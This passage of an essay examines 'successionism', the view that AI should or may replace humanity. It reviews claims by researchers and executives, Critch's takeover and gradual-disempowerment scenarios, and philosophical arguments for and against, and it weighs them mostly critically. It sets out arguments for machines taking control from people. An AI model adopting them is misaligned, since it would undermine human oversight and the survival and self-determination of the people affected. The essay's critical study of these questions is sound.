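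Alexander's distinction is real, since a handoverist would be appalled by a machine that killed people to make room for data centres. But if people could never take back the power they had given away, machines would have replaced them as decision-makers, however kindly the machines treated them. In this broader sense, accepting replacement may be fairly common even among people who have worried about AI for years.

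### What researchers have said

In October 2025 David Price wrote an essay for the *Wall Street Journal* about people who are untroubled by AI pushing humanity aside. Price calls their view "a niche position in the AI world" but says it has influential believers. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* quotes long passages from the essay.

Richard Sutton is the most eminent researcher among them. Price asked whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. He thought "it would be OK" if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be. His acceptance was conditional, and he didn't say that humans were in fact holding the universe back.

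Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality who works at Microsoft, told Price that AI researchers regularly discussed such ideas at dinners and parties. He said some researchers think that people who favour humans over AI have caught a "reprehensible mind virus". But he also said that few people really hold the belief, and that they happen to be "in stations of great influence". The idea may come up often because those few people talk about it a lot, or because others repeat it without quite meaning it.

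Sigal Samuel's Vox article *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "worthy successor" to humanity, held at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. Samuel found a room full of people who took the idea seriously. Attendees came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that help shape American AI policy, but she could name only the keynote speakers.

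Over drinks afterwards, a researcher from one of the major AI companies told her that it was okay if humans didn't survive at all. He reasoned that because developers had trained AI on human writing, the human spirit would in some sense live on. "So on the cosmic level," he said, "I'm okay with it." This is the most direct evidence that a current researcher at a leading company accepts human extinction, but readers can't check who he is or what he works on.

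Another guest, a biologist, hoped instead that people would merge with AI, though he thought only a select group would make it through. Some guests wanted to improve the human species, while others hoped for descendants that were no longer human. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, disagreed with the symposium's organiser and went there to argue that AI should remain a tool.

Samuel concludes that successionism is not a fringe view and is becoming highly influential. Her report supports the second claim better than the first. Faggella, who organised the event, told Carson that he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". If Faggella was even roughly right, successionists are rare outside such events, and a reporter can't learn how rare they are among AI researchers by attending one.

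### What executives and commentators have said

The best-known exchange on the subject was between two businessmen, Larry Page and Elon Musk, at a birthday party for Musk in 2015, according to Futurism's *Apocalypse Now, Hopefully*. The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Page, a co-founder of Google, called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in "cosmic evolution". Page thought it would be wrong to restrain digital minds and wanted to "let the best minds win", according to Slashdot's extracts. Musk disagreed, and Page accused him of "speciesism", or prejudice in favour of one's own species. Lovely writes in *Can Humanity Survive AI?* that Page has also reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness as "sentimental nonsense".

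In Tegmark's account, Page both expects replacement and welcomes it. But the evidence is other people's memories of a private argument at a party, which are much weaker evidence than Sutton's answers to a reporter.

Musk's position seems to have changed. On 5 October 2026 he posted on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many people took Musk to mean that machines should replace us, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called the post terrifying. The post does sound like approval of a future that belongs to machines, but it is only one sentence long and leaves open whether any people would still be around.

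Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, used the same image in a 2017 blog post, "The Merge", writing that people could be the bootloader for digital intelligence and then "fade into an evolutionary tree branch", or could find a way to merge with it. Truthdig's *Sam Altman's Dangerous Singularity Delusions* takes this to mean that Altman regards human extinction as the best case. That is unfair, because he offers the merger as a way to avoid fading out. But a merger in which everybody became software might still leave no biological humans, and whether that counts as extinction depends on whether an uploaded person is still human.

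Vox also includes supporters of effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that wants to develop advanced AI as fast as possible. Its founder, the physicist and entrepreneur Guillaume Verdon, has written that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", which is close to successionism. There is less evidence that his more famous supporters hold this view. Garry Tan, who runs the start-up investor Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile and invested in Verdon's company. Someone could do both simply because he likes fast technological progress and expects to make money from it.

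Statements by founders and investors aren't evidence of how many researchers agree with them. They still matter because executives, unlike most researchers, can choose what a company builds.

### Are AI developers mostly utilitarians?

AI Frontiers claims more broadly that a large fraction of the people who develop AI are utilitarians or lean heavily that way. It uses the term for people who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel, whatever their species. This view might favour giving the future to machines if they could be far happier and far more numerous than people.

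If the claim about developers were true, it would suggest that many of them could be persuaded to accept replacement. But AI Frontiers cites no survey of developers' moral views. Most of its evidence is about the personal ties that people at AI companies, especially Anthropic, have to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible and has many utilitarian members. It mentions a shared house, two marriages and a habit of hiring from the same circles. It also says that people from the movement lead AI alignment work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

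These connections show that effective altruists hold important jobs, but not what share of developers are utilitarians or what any particular person would do if human survival and total wellbeing conflicted. AI Frontiers admits that perhaps none of the people it names would endorse human extinction. Even if half of all developers leaned utilitarian, and a tenth of those would accept extinction for the sake of happier machines, that would be only 5 percent of developers.

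Critch's 10 percent, the people who think AI will be morally superior, need not be utilitarians, although AI Frontiers also treats them as a sign of how common utilitarian thinking is. They could expect machines to be more honest or less cruel than us without caring about total wellbeing. Two of AI Frontiers' other examples come from writers associated with Forethought, a research organisation, not from people who build AI. One of them, Tom Davidson, wrote that "human takeover might be worse than AI takeover", but AI Frontiers concedes that he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy.

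In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They far outnumber the people quoted in articles about successionism, and their signatures suggest that many employees care how fast the technology advances and will say so publicly.

But signing a letter about the pace of AI isn't the same as opposing replacement. A follower of Faggella might sign because he thinks haste would produce an unworthy successor. Another employee might find replacement repulsive and still refuse to sign, because she thinks a less careful company would take the lead. Even if every signatory opposed replacement, 5 or 10 percent of their colleagues could still favour it. Employees of AI companies also include lawyers and salespeople, not only researchers.

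### Would a small minority matter?

A small minority can't win a vote, but some decisions don't need one. Suppose an AI company has a system that could take control of the world if anybody released it. Any of 100 employees could release it alone, and each has an independent 1 percent chance of wanting to. The chance that at least one of them wants to is

1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63 percent

If the company instead requires three employees, picked at random, to turn their keys together, the chance that all three want to is one in a million. So the company's rules could matter much more than whether 1 percent or 5 percent of its staff are successionists. The three-key rule would work less well if successionists could arrange to be on duty together.

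Accepting extinction is also very different from being willing to cause it. Most people who casually say that humanity's time is up would not commit a crime to hasten its end. If only one in a hundred successionists would release the system, the 63 percent falls to about 1 percent. AI Frontiers describes a worrying case in which acting would feel more justified. If the public voted to keep humans in charge, a few utilitarian employees might think the voters were making a terrible moral mistake and release AIs that shared the employees' values.

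Critch's argument about minorities doesn't require anybody to release anything. He divides the future like this:

| Outcome | Critch's probability in 2024 |
|---|---|
| People lose control of one of the first AI systems with general, human-level abilities, and die out | 35% |
| People avoid that, but gradually cede control of the Earth to machines and die out | 50% |
| Humanity survives | 15% |

He expected most of the early losses of control to happen by 2030. If humanity gets past that stage, by his figures there is still a 77 percent chance (50 out of 65) that it will die out. He thought this slower process would most likely become irreversible between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050.

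The slower process works through the economy. Some industries, such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, can serve machines as well as people. Others, such as health care, farming and education, mainly serve people. Once AI can do every job, companies could run the first group without human workers or customers, building machines that build more machines. That economy would grow quickly and could gradually ruin the conditions people need to live, through pollution, resource depletion or war.

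Critch expects between 1 and 10 percent of people to tolerate this. Their companies would grow faster than those of people who insisted on keeping humans involved, so they would become more and more powerful, until they too died and machines replaced them. Obedient AI wouldn't prevent it, because the machines would be obeying these people.

This 1 to 10 percent is an estimate for humanity in the future, separate from Critch's similar estimate for AI developers today. It includes people who would think that machines deserved to inherit the Earth, but also people who would be selfish or short-sighted, like an oil executive who ignores global warming, and perhaps people in love with an AI. The argument could therefore hold even if hardly anyone was a successionist by conviction.

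A simple calculation shows why a minority might be enough. Let s be the share of the economy that tolerant people control at the start. Suppose that their part multiplies by a factor g each year and everyone else's by a factor h. They control half the economy after

ln((1 − s)/s) ÷ ln(g/h) years

If the rest of the economy grows by 10 percent a year, the results are:

| Starting share | Tolerant part grows 30% a year | Tolerant part grows 50% a year |
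|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28 years | 15 years |
| 10% | 13 years | 7 years |

Starting with a share ten times as large only halves the time. The difference in growth rates matters at least as much as the size of the minority, so Critch doesn't need a precise count of the people who would accept being replaced. But the calculation holds only if everyone else lets this happen. Machines need land, electricity and minerals, and governments could tax companies that employed no people, refuse them permits or shut them down.

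Critch's readers raised this problem in several ways. One pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold the large majority of economic and political power. The reader thought the hard part would be getting people to agree that they were heading for extinction and on what to do about it, and that AI could help with both. People would also have years to use AI for this, since Critch expects the process to be slow.

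That is a strong reply, but it depends on people recognizing the danger while they can still act. Each new automated mine or factory might look like an ordinary investment. By the time most people agreed that the machine economy threatened their lives, they might depend on it for electricity and defence. Critch proposes building up industries that care for people, so that humans keep economic and political power. He founded a health care company partly for this reason, so he also has a financial interest in the proposal.

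Another reader doubted that the slow process would ever happen, because technology advanced enough to run a whole economy without people would probably also make it easy to kill everyone, by accident or on purpose. Humanity would therefore die quickly or not in this way at all. Critch agreed that if everybody were dead by 2035, a loss of control would be the likelier cause. He said his 50 percent figure applied to cases in which people had already avoided that, and the last deaths might not come until 2050.

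The same reader asked how people could keep laws protecting human industries once they had no economic, political or military power to enforce them. Critch replied that they couldn't, and that keeping some of that power was the whole point. Another reader doubted that protecting particular industries would help, because machines can multiply so much faster than people that anything specific to humans would soon be tiny by comparison. If so, Critch's remedy is too weak, but his warning is more serious, because even a majority opposed to replacement might be unable to prevent it.

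Critch describes a believable way for a few people to cause an outcome most people would reject. His 50 percent figure is much harder to believe. He doesn't derive it from anything, and it requires governments to fail to protect their people for a decade or more, while some of those people are still rich, armed and able to vote.

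## Are there good reasons to accept being replaced?

The number of people who would accept replacement doesn't show whether their reasons are good. They give several, and someone could reject most of them and still find one convincing. The simplest is that machines will take over whatever anyone thinks about it.

### "It's going to happen anyway"

Sutton put this argument to Patel in September 2025, in four steps:

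1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually figure out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

He concludes that succession is inevitable, either to AI or to humans whom AI has augmented. Patel agreed with all four steps.

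Step 1 is true today, but people can stop a technology without agreeing on how to run the world. Governments that agreed on little else phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. A ban on superintelligence would be much harder to keep, because breaking it could bring wealth and military power, and it would have to last forever. If the ban has a 5 percent chance of collapsing each decade, the chance that it lasts 200 years is 0.95^20, or about 36 percent, and the chance that it lasts a thousand years is about 0.6 percent. On those figures, "inevitable" is close to accurate. But if people get better at enforcing the ban, and the chance of collapse halves every decade, there is about a 90 percent chance that it never collapses. Sutton's conclusion therefore depends on whether institutions improve, which we can't tell from the lack of a world government today.

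Step 2 is stronger than the argument requires, since engineers have already scaled up AI without understanding it very well. Step 3 is likely if nobody stops the researchers, so it depends on step 1.

Step 4 is harder to judge. Among humans, the most intelligent don't reliably hold the most power. Sutton himself remarked to Patel that most of humanity has no influence over who controls the atom bombs, and that those who do control them are not the most intelligent people alive. The gap between humans and chimpanzees may again be a better guide than the gaps among humans. But humans design AI systems, and can choose their goals and own their electricity supply, whereas chimpanzees had no such control over humans. A superintelligent system that did what its owners wanted might make them very powerful without having any power of its own.

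The conclusion also covers two different futures. If people used AI to improve their own minds and went on making the decisions, machines would not have replaced them. In *Should The Future Be Human?*, Scott Alexander doubts that this would last. He points out that for about ten years after a computer beat the world chess champion, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program alone, but now the grandmaster adds nothing. If other kinds of thinking go the same way, people who merged with AI would soon fall behind AI that hadn't merged with anyone.

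So Sutton's argument makes succession plausible in the long run, but not inevitable. Even if it were inevitable, that wouldn't make it good. Everybody dies, and we still think it matters when and how. If machines will take over whatever anyone does, they don't need our help, so inevitability can't be a reason to hurry them along. Nina Panickssery, who writes about AI, makes a similar distinction in *Why I am not a successionist*. She would understand someone who thought humanity was doomed and took comfort in the survival of other minds, but she objects to people who say we should choose to be replaced.

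Sutton thinks succession is inevitable, but he also gives separate reasons to feel positive about it, while accepting that some forms would be bad. He says people have tried to understand their own minds for thousands of years, and building intelligence would be a great success in that effort. He also describes four great stages of the universe, in which dust forms stars, stars make planets, planets give rise to life, and living things give rise to designed beings. He thinks we should be proud to bring about the last stage.

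We might well be proud of understanding intelligence, but we could understand it without handing anything over to AI. The argument from the four stages is less persuasive, because a later stage isn't better just for being later. Many physicists expect the universe to end up cold and dark, but that doesn't mean we should help bring it about.

People may also find inevitability attractive for reasons that have little to do with evidence. Jan Kulveit argues in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that the dangers of AI are painful to think about, and he expects ideologies that present replacement as desirable, heroic or inevitable to spread because they can relieve that pain. This is a good reason to check the arguments carefully, but it doesn't refute them, because a comforting belief can still be true.

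### Machines as our children

Parents don't usually think it a tragedy that their children will outlive them and run the world differently. Some people think we should feel the same way about machines:

1. People should be willing to let their children succeed them, even if the children turn out very different.
2. Intelligent machines would be humanity's children.
3. So people should be willing to let intelligent machines succeed them.

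Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the comparison between intelligent machines and children famous in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He expected people to live well for a while on the machines' labour. Eventually the machines would leave to seek their own fortunes, as grown children do, and humanity would fade away like an elderly parent. He thought little need be lost, because the machines would carry on our culture. Some people might even go with them, by having a robot surgeon move their minds into a computer piece by piece.

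Sutton says we can choose to see AIs as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to see them as something alien and be horrified. Sam Altman likewise wrote in 2017 that "we will be the first species ever to design our own descendants", according to The Nation's *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun*.

The comparison between AIs and children has some merit. Adoption shows that a child need not share its parents' genes, and AI systems get much of their knowledge from human writing. Parents owe their children care, a decent upbringing and, eventually, their freedom. If AIs can suffer, the people who make them may well owe them something similar.

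But children also have duties. They aren't entitled to throw their parents out of the house, and most societies expect them to help their parents in old age. They inherit after their parents have died of something the children didn't cause. A machine that took over the world while people were still using it would be more like a son who locks his parents out of their house than like an heir.

Most people are also not the parents of any AI. A couple can leave their own house to their brilliant daughter, but not their neighbours' houses, however proud they are of her and however well she would look after them. The few thousand people who build the most advanced AI systems are in much the same position towards the other eight billion.

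Another difference is that parents don't understand how their children's minds work, while Sutton himself expects designers to understand AIs well enough to change them. If so, designers are more responsible for the result than parents are. We don't usually blame a mother for her grown son's politics, because she could only influence them. If a company could decide what its AI cared about, it couldn't excuse a bad result by saying that children always have strange values.

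Patel pointed out to Sutton that kinship is not enough in any case. Nazis were human, but we would worry about handing power to the next generation if we knew they would be Nazis. Sutton replied that how people feel about change depends on what they think of the present, which he thinks is "pretty bad". But a person can dislike the present and still care what replaces it. Patel gave the example of Russia in the early 1900s, where someone tired of the tsar would have had good reason to ask what kind of change a revolution would bring before supporting it.

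Patel suggested that we treat AIs as good parents treat their children, making sure that they are honest and refuse to do harm, but not planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there were any universal values to teach. Patel didn't think so, but said that parents raise decent children without first settling what morality is.

Panickssery has no objection to humans gradually becoming something else, as our ape-like ancestors gradually became human, provided that each generation comes from the one before and endorses the change. She contrasts this with a story in which chimpanzees raise llamas for meat. The llamas become very clever and morally good, peacefully sterilize the chimpanzees and take over the planet. They exist because of the chimpanzees but are not their descendants. She thinks the AI systems people are building resemble the llamas.

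She has also considered a faster version, in which a computer simulates her family and all their descendants evolving at enormous speed, with no errors and with every person in the chain living a real life. She thinks it might then be fine for the final generation to come out and repopulate the world. She insists on simulating everybody because she values her children for themselves, and not only for the grandchildren they might produce. Her view is therefore more flexible than a simple attachment to human biology, but it is also harder to say exactly where she would draw the line.

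### Would happy machines be as good as happy people?

Matthew Barnett, a co-founder of the AI start-up Mechanize, thinks that many people who want to delay AI have not followed their own principles. A lot of them lean towards utilitarianism and say that the future could contain so many happy lives that even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs everything people would lose by waiting. Barnett agrees that this makes sense for an asteroid, which would leave nobody behind. He thinks an AI takeover is different:

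1. Wellbeing matters equally, whatever kind of being has it.
2. If AIs replaced humans, civilization would continue and could contain as much wellbeing as a human civilization.
3. So someone who cares only about total wellbeing has no basic reason to prefer a human future.

He argues that an AI civilization could turn out far better or far worse than ours, and that without evidence people should suspend judgement instead of assuming that the human one would be better. He doesn't claim to know that AIs would be happy.

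A little algebra shows how much depends on this. If delaying AI lowers the chance of a takeover by p, then the long-term benefit is

p × (H − A)

where H is the value of a human future and A is the value of the future that AIs would create. For an asteroid, A is zero and the benefit is enormous. If A equals H, there is no long-term benefit at all, which is Barnett's point. But suppose that H is a quadrillion happy lives, that an AI future would be 99 percent as good, and that a delay lowers the chance of a takeover by one percentage point. The benefit is then 0.01 × 0.01 × 10^15, or 100 billion lives, which is about 12 times the number of people now alive. A utilitarian who thinks that AIs would be almost as good as humans should therefore still care a great deal about preventing a takeover. For Barnett's argument to work, the AI future has to be at least as good on average.

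Whether it would be depends first of all on whether AIs would have experiences that matter. Let c be the chance that they would, and let m be the value of a civilization of conscious AIs, as a multiple of H. If a civilization without experiences is worth nothing, then

A = c × m × H

If there is a 50 percent chance that the AIs replacing us would be conscious, a conscious AI civilization would have to be twice as good as ours to make up for the risk that nobody is there to enjoy it. If the chance is 10 percent, it would have to be ten times as good. That is possible, because machines could greatly outnumber us and their designers could make them happy. But the value of a conscious AI civilization could also be negative, because AIs might suffer. There is no particular reason to expect that selecting AIs for useful work would make them enjoy it.

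Barnett accepts that doubts about consciousness could support a utilitarian case for delay, but says he has seen few people make it. He adds that many effective altruists think consciousness depends on what a system computes, not on what it is made of. But an argument can be good even if few people have made it. Alexander describes two possibilities. If we are lucky, anything clever enough to outcompete us will be at least as conscious as we are. Or consciousness may come with only a few of the many ways to process information, in which case the most successful machines might feel nothing. He thinks that would be a loss, perhaps a total one.

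Barnett says that killing everyone would be a moral disaster for the people alive at the time, even if the AIs that replaced us were just as valuable. But he thinks that people alive today have a strong interest in getting advanced AI soon, because it might cure ageing before they die. He thinks delay makes sense for someone who puts the risk of extinction above about 50 percent, but someone who puts it below about 15 percent would do better to speed up AI development.

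The choice is usually between AI now and AI later, and people of different ages have different interests in it. Suppose that waiting ten years would cut the chance of extinction from 15 percent to 7.5 percent, and that if AI doesn't cause extinction, it will cure ageing as soon as it arrives. Ingrid is 25 and has a 1 percent chance of dying during the wait. Her chance of living to see the cure is 85 percent without the delay and 0.99 × 0.925, or about 92 percent, with it. Her grandfather has a 50 percent chance of dying during the wait, so the delay lowers his chance of seeing the cure from 85 percent to about 46 percent. If both care only about staying alive, Ingrid should prefer to wait and her grandfather should prefer AI now. If waiting didn't make AI safer, both should prefer AI now.

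### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella wants humanity to give way only to a machine that deserves to replace it. Futurism reports that he thinks creating such a machine should be the purpose of developing AI. The machine must surpass humanity in capability, intelligence and the ability to survive, and he singles out two other traits it must have, consciousness and "autopoiesis". In biology, autopoiesis is the way a living thing keeps producing itself, but Faggella uses the word for the ability to keep evolving and creating new kinds of experience and value.

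His argument runs roughly like this:

1. Moral value depends on traits like these, and not on being human.
2. A machine could have them to a much greater degree than people do.
3. The beings with the most moral value should decide the future.
4. So if people can build such a machine, they should let it take over.

Mattering more doesn't give anyone a right to rule, which is a problem for premise 3. Most people think doctors should save a child before a dog, but they don't conclude that the child should run the hospital. Faggella could reply that his successor would also govern much better. That would be an excellent reason to ask for its advice, but a weaker reason to give it power that people could never take back, since we normally want even very competent rulers to be removable.

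Premise 1 also has problems. Faggella calls what is ultimately valuable "potentia", meaning roughly the whole range of powers that living things use to persist and grow. Critics object that people who treat a single quantity as the source of all value tend to get absurd results when they imagine maximising it. For example, some technologists say that complexity is what matters. By one standard mathematical measure, a string of random digits is as complex as a string of that length can be, and nobody would give up the human race for random digits. One sympathetic reader of Faggella says that this misses his point, which is to ask what kind of process should shape the future, without assuming that humans must always be in charge. That is a reasonable question, but asking it doesn't commit anyone to premise 3.

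Even someone who accepted the whole argument would need a way to recognise a worthy successor, and nobody has a test for consciousness. Asking the machine doesn't help much, because it will have learned from a vast amount of human writing about feelings and could talk about them convincingly whether or not it had any. Claude 3.5 Haiku couldn't accurately describe how it had done a sum, and describing an inner life is presumably harder.

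Its values would be difficult to check too. If a machine passes n independent tests without failing, statisticians can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 perfect results, the rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent. More tests would lower that figure, but the main obstacle is that they can't reproduce the situation that matters, in which people can no longer stop the machine. People could observe its behavior then only when it was too late for the result to be useful.

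Faggella's supporters might say that nobody can fully test human rulers before they take office either, which is why most countries limit their terms and powers. People could treat machines the same way, giving them more responsibility as they earned it and keeping the ability to take it back, but then even very capable machines would be working for people rather than replacing them.

People who think on a cosmic scale should also be in less of a hurry than anyone else. If the future could last a billion years, waiting a thousand years to hand it over would use up a millionth of it. The wait would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of picking the wrong successor by more than one in a million. The risk that a careless company might build an unworthy successor in the meantime would be a good reason to stop that company, but would justify handing over early to a machine that nobody had been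 able to check only in desperation.

Alexander says that creating a successor we could be proud of takes the same kind of work as creating one we could trust with the decision about humanity's fate. He would rather people did that work than assume they will get an AI they like.

Some people would object even if the checks succeeded. Zhou (2026), in *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, responds to a later essay in which Alexander wrote that if a superintelligence had godlike intelligence and benevolence, all we should do is tell it "Please arrange the universe as you see fit." Zhou describes a friend who asked Claude to improve a computer-assisted speedrun of Pokémon Blue, an attempt to finish the game as fast as possible. The friend had never run the game before, but he had a world record after a couple of days. There is something odd about such a record, because much of the point of setting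 one is to become good at the game.

A benevolent machine would presumably leave people some things to do for themselves. But people would be doing them by permission, like a child whose father lets her stir the soup. Some would mind this very much, and others would readily accept it in exchange for a world without disease. How much it matters depends on how much people value running their own lives, apart from how well those lives go.

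### Is it prejudice to side with humans?

When Larry Page called Elon Musk a "speciesist", he was comparing a preference for humans with racism. Spelled out, the charge is:

1. It is wrong to favour someone merely for belonging to your own group.
2. People who prefer humans to equally valuable machines are doing exactly that.
3. So their preference is wrong.

Barnett suggests testing an argument for protecting "human values" from AI by replacing that phrase with "North American values" and seeing whether the argument still sounds reasonable.

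Alexander answers with a story about an alien fleet coming to kill everyone and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and are conscious individuals with hopes and dreams. He bets that even Page would fight them. Calling this prejudice would be as strange as calling Native Americans racist for not wanting English colonists to wipe them out. The aliens would be violating basic rights to life, liberty and property, and Alexander thinks that if they want to kill us, they aren't as superior as they suppose.

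This is a good answer to anyone who would let machines replace us by force. People can accept it without being especially fond of humans, since the same rights would protect peaceful aliens from us. But it leaves open what to think of machines that would replace us without violating anyone's rights.

The philosopher Bernard Williams went further in "The Human Prejudice", an essay published in 2006, after his death. He argued that the universe has no point of view, so humans are neither important nor unimportant from it. Humans are important to us, and no higher authority can overrule that judgment. Sutton asks people to set aside being human and look at succession as the universe would, which Williams thought was impossible. If Williams is right, Sutton is still judging from a human point of view. He finds the idea of designed minds inspiring, and other people are free to disagree.

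Williams also denied that siding with humans is like racism. Racists have usually felt a need to back up their preference with false claims about other people's intelligence or character, because colour is so obviously not a reason by itself. But "She's a human being" is a good reason to pull a stranger out of a river, and nobody asks for a further one. He, too, imagined aliens, but his are benevolent, fair-minded and far-sighted. They study humanity and conclude that our part of the universe will never improve while we are in it. Some people might be persuaded and offer to help the aliens. Williams thought the only question left then would be whose side you were on.

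I. J. Good's machines and Faggella's successor resemble these aliens, and many people will find that Williams describes their reaction exactly. But his reply would have less force against a racist who dropped the false claims and appealed only to loyalty. Loyalty to humans also wouldn't be enough to justify tormenting billions of machines that could feel pain. Williams gives us a strong reason to think we may be partial to humans, but not to think we may do anything at all on their behalf.

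Panickssery defends a more modest partiality. She agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of moral value that required biological humans, but she prefers her own kind as she prefers her own family. She would not agree to kill or sterilize her relatives so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she doesn't think she has to prove that her relatives are objectively better. She doesn't expect strangers to prefer her family to theirs, but she expects everybody to have an interest in being free to love their own.

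She says that biology has hardwired her to prefer humans. One of her readers replied that biology had also given him a strong desire to hurt people who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. He is right that having an impulse is no reason to approve of it. But when people think carefully about these impulses, they usually reject their wish to hurt opponents and keep their love for their families. Preferring humans seems more like loving one's family.

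The comparison with family also shows that the preference has limits. A father can rightly feed his own daughter first, but it would be wrong for him to take food from a starving child to give her a second helping. In the same way, partiality is a good reason to keep a place in the future for humans, but a poor reason to deny one to machines that can feel.

### Who has to agree?

Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary rather than imposed on people, and called this a very important point. That view is hard to reconcile with a takeover that will happen whether people like it or not.

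Most people don't seem to want to be replaced. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that slightly more than 2,000 Americans polled by Blue Rose Research did not find Silicon Valley's visions of an AI utopia desirable. The essay also discusses an interview with Tao Lin, who works on safeguards at Anthropic. He expects AI to make nearly everyone permanently unemployable, and said that people "should be angry at me and everyone else developing AI". He added that he lives in a bubble and won't meet those people. Lin was talking about jobs, not extinction, but he still expects to help impose this change on people who haven't agreed to it.

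Successionists could point out that nobody voted on the industrial revolution either. If every new technology needed everyone's consent, a single person could block all of them, so a majority vote is usually the best we can do for ordinary changes. But a majority can change its mind about a tax or a railway. If it handed all power to machines for good, it would bind the people who voted against, children too young to vote and people not yet born. A majority vote also couldn't make it acceptable to kill the minority.

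Sutton is wary of control because he thinks it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the future go the way one wants, when other people want something else and conflict follows. He would rather people concentrated on their own lives and families. This argument counts against building a superintelligence at least as much as against restricting one. A company that creates machines to inherit the Earth is also making the future go the way it wants, including for people who might have preferred to be left alone with their families.

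### Killed, or childless by choice

Suppose 80 billion machine minds are ready to take over the Earth. They are conscious and happier than we are, but there is no room for them while people are here. In one version, they kill all eight billion people overnight, painlessly and without warning. In the other, everyone freely decides not to have children, and the minds take over when the last person dies of old age, 120 years later.

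The philosopher Émile Torres distinguishes between the process of going extinct and the state of being extinct, and groups people's views on extinction by superintelligence according to which of the two they think is bad. Torres mostly favours the view that only the process can be bad, because of the suffering and early deaths it involves. Others think a world without humans would be a further loss, however gently it came about. A third group thinks such a world would be better, though most of its members still oppose killing anyone to bring it about.

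The successors are the same in both stories, which differ only in how people make way for them. The table shows how that difference affects the main objections.

| Objection | Machines kill everyone | Everyone chooses childlessness |
|---|---|---|
| It cuts people's lives short | Holds | Disappears |
| People didn't agree to it | Holds | Disappears |
| The last people suffer | Disappears | Holds |
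| Human ways of life come to an end | Holds | Holds |

Someone who thinks only the process matters will condemn the killing but have little objection to the childlessness, apart from its effects on the last generations. Those effects could be serious. Much of what people do, such as searching for a cure for cancer or restoring a cathedral, makes sense partly because others will come after them. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that many of us would lose heart if we knew nobody would come after us. Machines could nurse the last old people and keep the electricity running, but they couldn't easily replace the motivation people get from expecting future generations.

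Both stories still involve the loss of human ways of life. Machines could look after the museums and play our music, but there would be no more weddings, family jokes or children learning to ride bicycles, unless the machines chose to have something similar. For some people this is the most important objection. Others who believe in further losses would not see one here. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought that a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest of conceivable crimes, but only because of the happiness that would never exist, and in this story there is more happiness than before. Some philosophers use "human" to include any descendants of ours with at least our moral status, including machines. Although the first story includes the worst massacre in history, neither story ends in human extinction in this sense if the machines count as our descendants.

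The stories are a serious problem for anyone who cares only about total wellbeing. If people have an average of 40 years left to live, the killing destroys 8 billion × 40, or 320 billion, years of human life. But it lets the machines start 120 years sooner, which adds 80 billion × 120, or 9.6 trillion, years of happier life. That is 30 times as much, so a strict utilitarian would have to prefer the killing. Utilitarians can reply that the story is unrealistic and that in practice a policy of killing people for the greater good would end badly, which is very likely true. But most people think the killing would be wrong even if the numbers were exactly these, and if they are right, total wellbeing can't be the only thing that matters. Barnett doesn't appear to think it is, since he gives considerable weight to the lives of people who already exist.

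Panickssery's objection is different in the second story. Nobody overrides her preference for her own kind, but she wouldn't join in the decision, because she wants humanity to have descendants. So the story couldn't happen in a world with even a fairly small number of people like her. Torres cites estimates that a population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to survive. If only one person in 100,000 wanted to continue the human race, that would still be 80,000 people, and humanity would go on if enough of them were young and could find one another.

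If humanity did die out because people stopped having children, it would therefore probably not be by free choice alone. Machines might have talked people into it, and a superintelligence could be so persuasive that it would be hard to say whether they had chosen freely. A majority might have decided that having an unenhanced child was cruel and banned it, a possibility that one of Panickssery's readers raised. Or people might have drifted into it, as in a scenario Alexander imagines, where humans die out because robots are more fun than real relationships. Each person in that scenario makes a free choice about his own life, but nobody decides that humanity should end, so it would be misleading to say that humanity had agreed to be replaced.

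Both stories also depend on there being no room for humans and machines together, which none of the arguments for replacement shows. Another of Panickssery's readers proposed dividing the universe so that people who want ordinary human lives get everything within a billion light years, and those who want to fill space with as much value as possible get the rest. If the reachable universe extends about ten billion light years, as a further reader suggested, the first group would get about a thousandth of its volume. Successionists would lose very little, and everyone else would have more space than they could ever use. Some disagreements would remain, because people who care about the suffering of animals or machines would still care about it when it happens far away.

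Torres doubts that coexistence would last, arguing that minds far superior to ours would find us useless and in the way, and would want our resources for something better. Torres may be right about what such minds would do if unrestrained. But Faggella should not call machines worthy if they would remove us to gain a thousandth of the universe, and people who expect machines to behave like that have a strong reason not to put them in charge.
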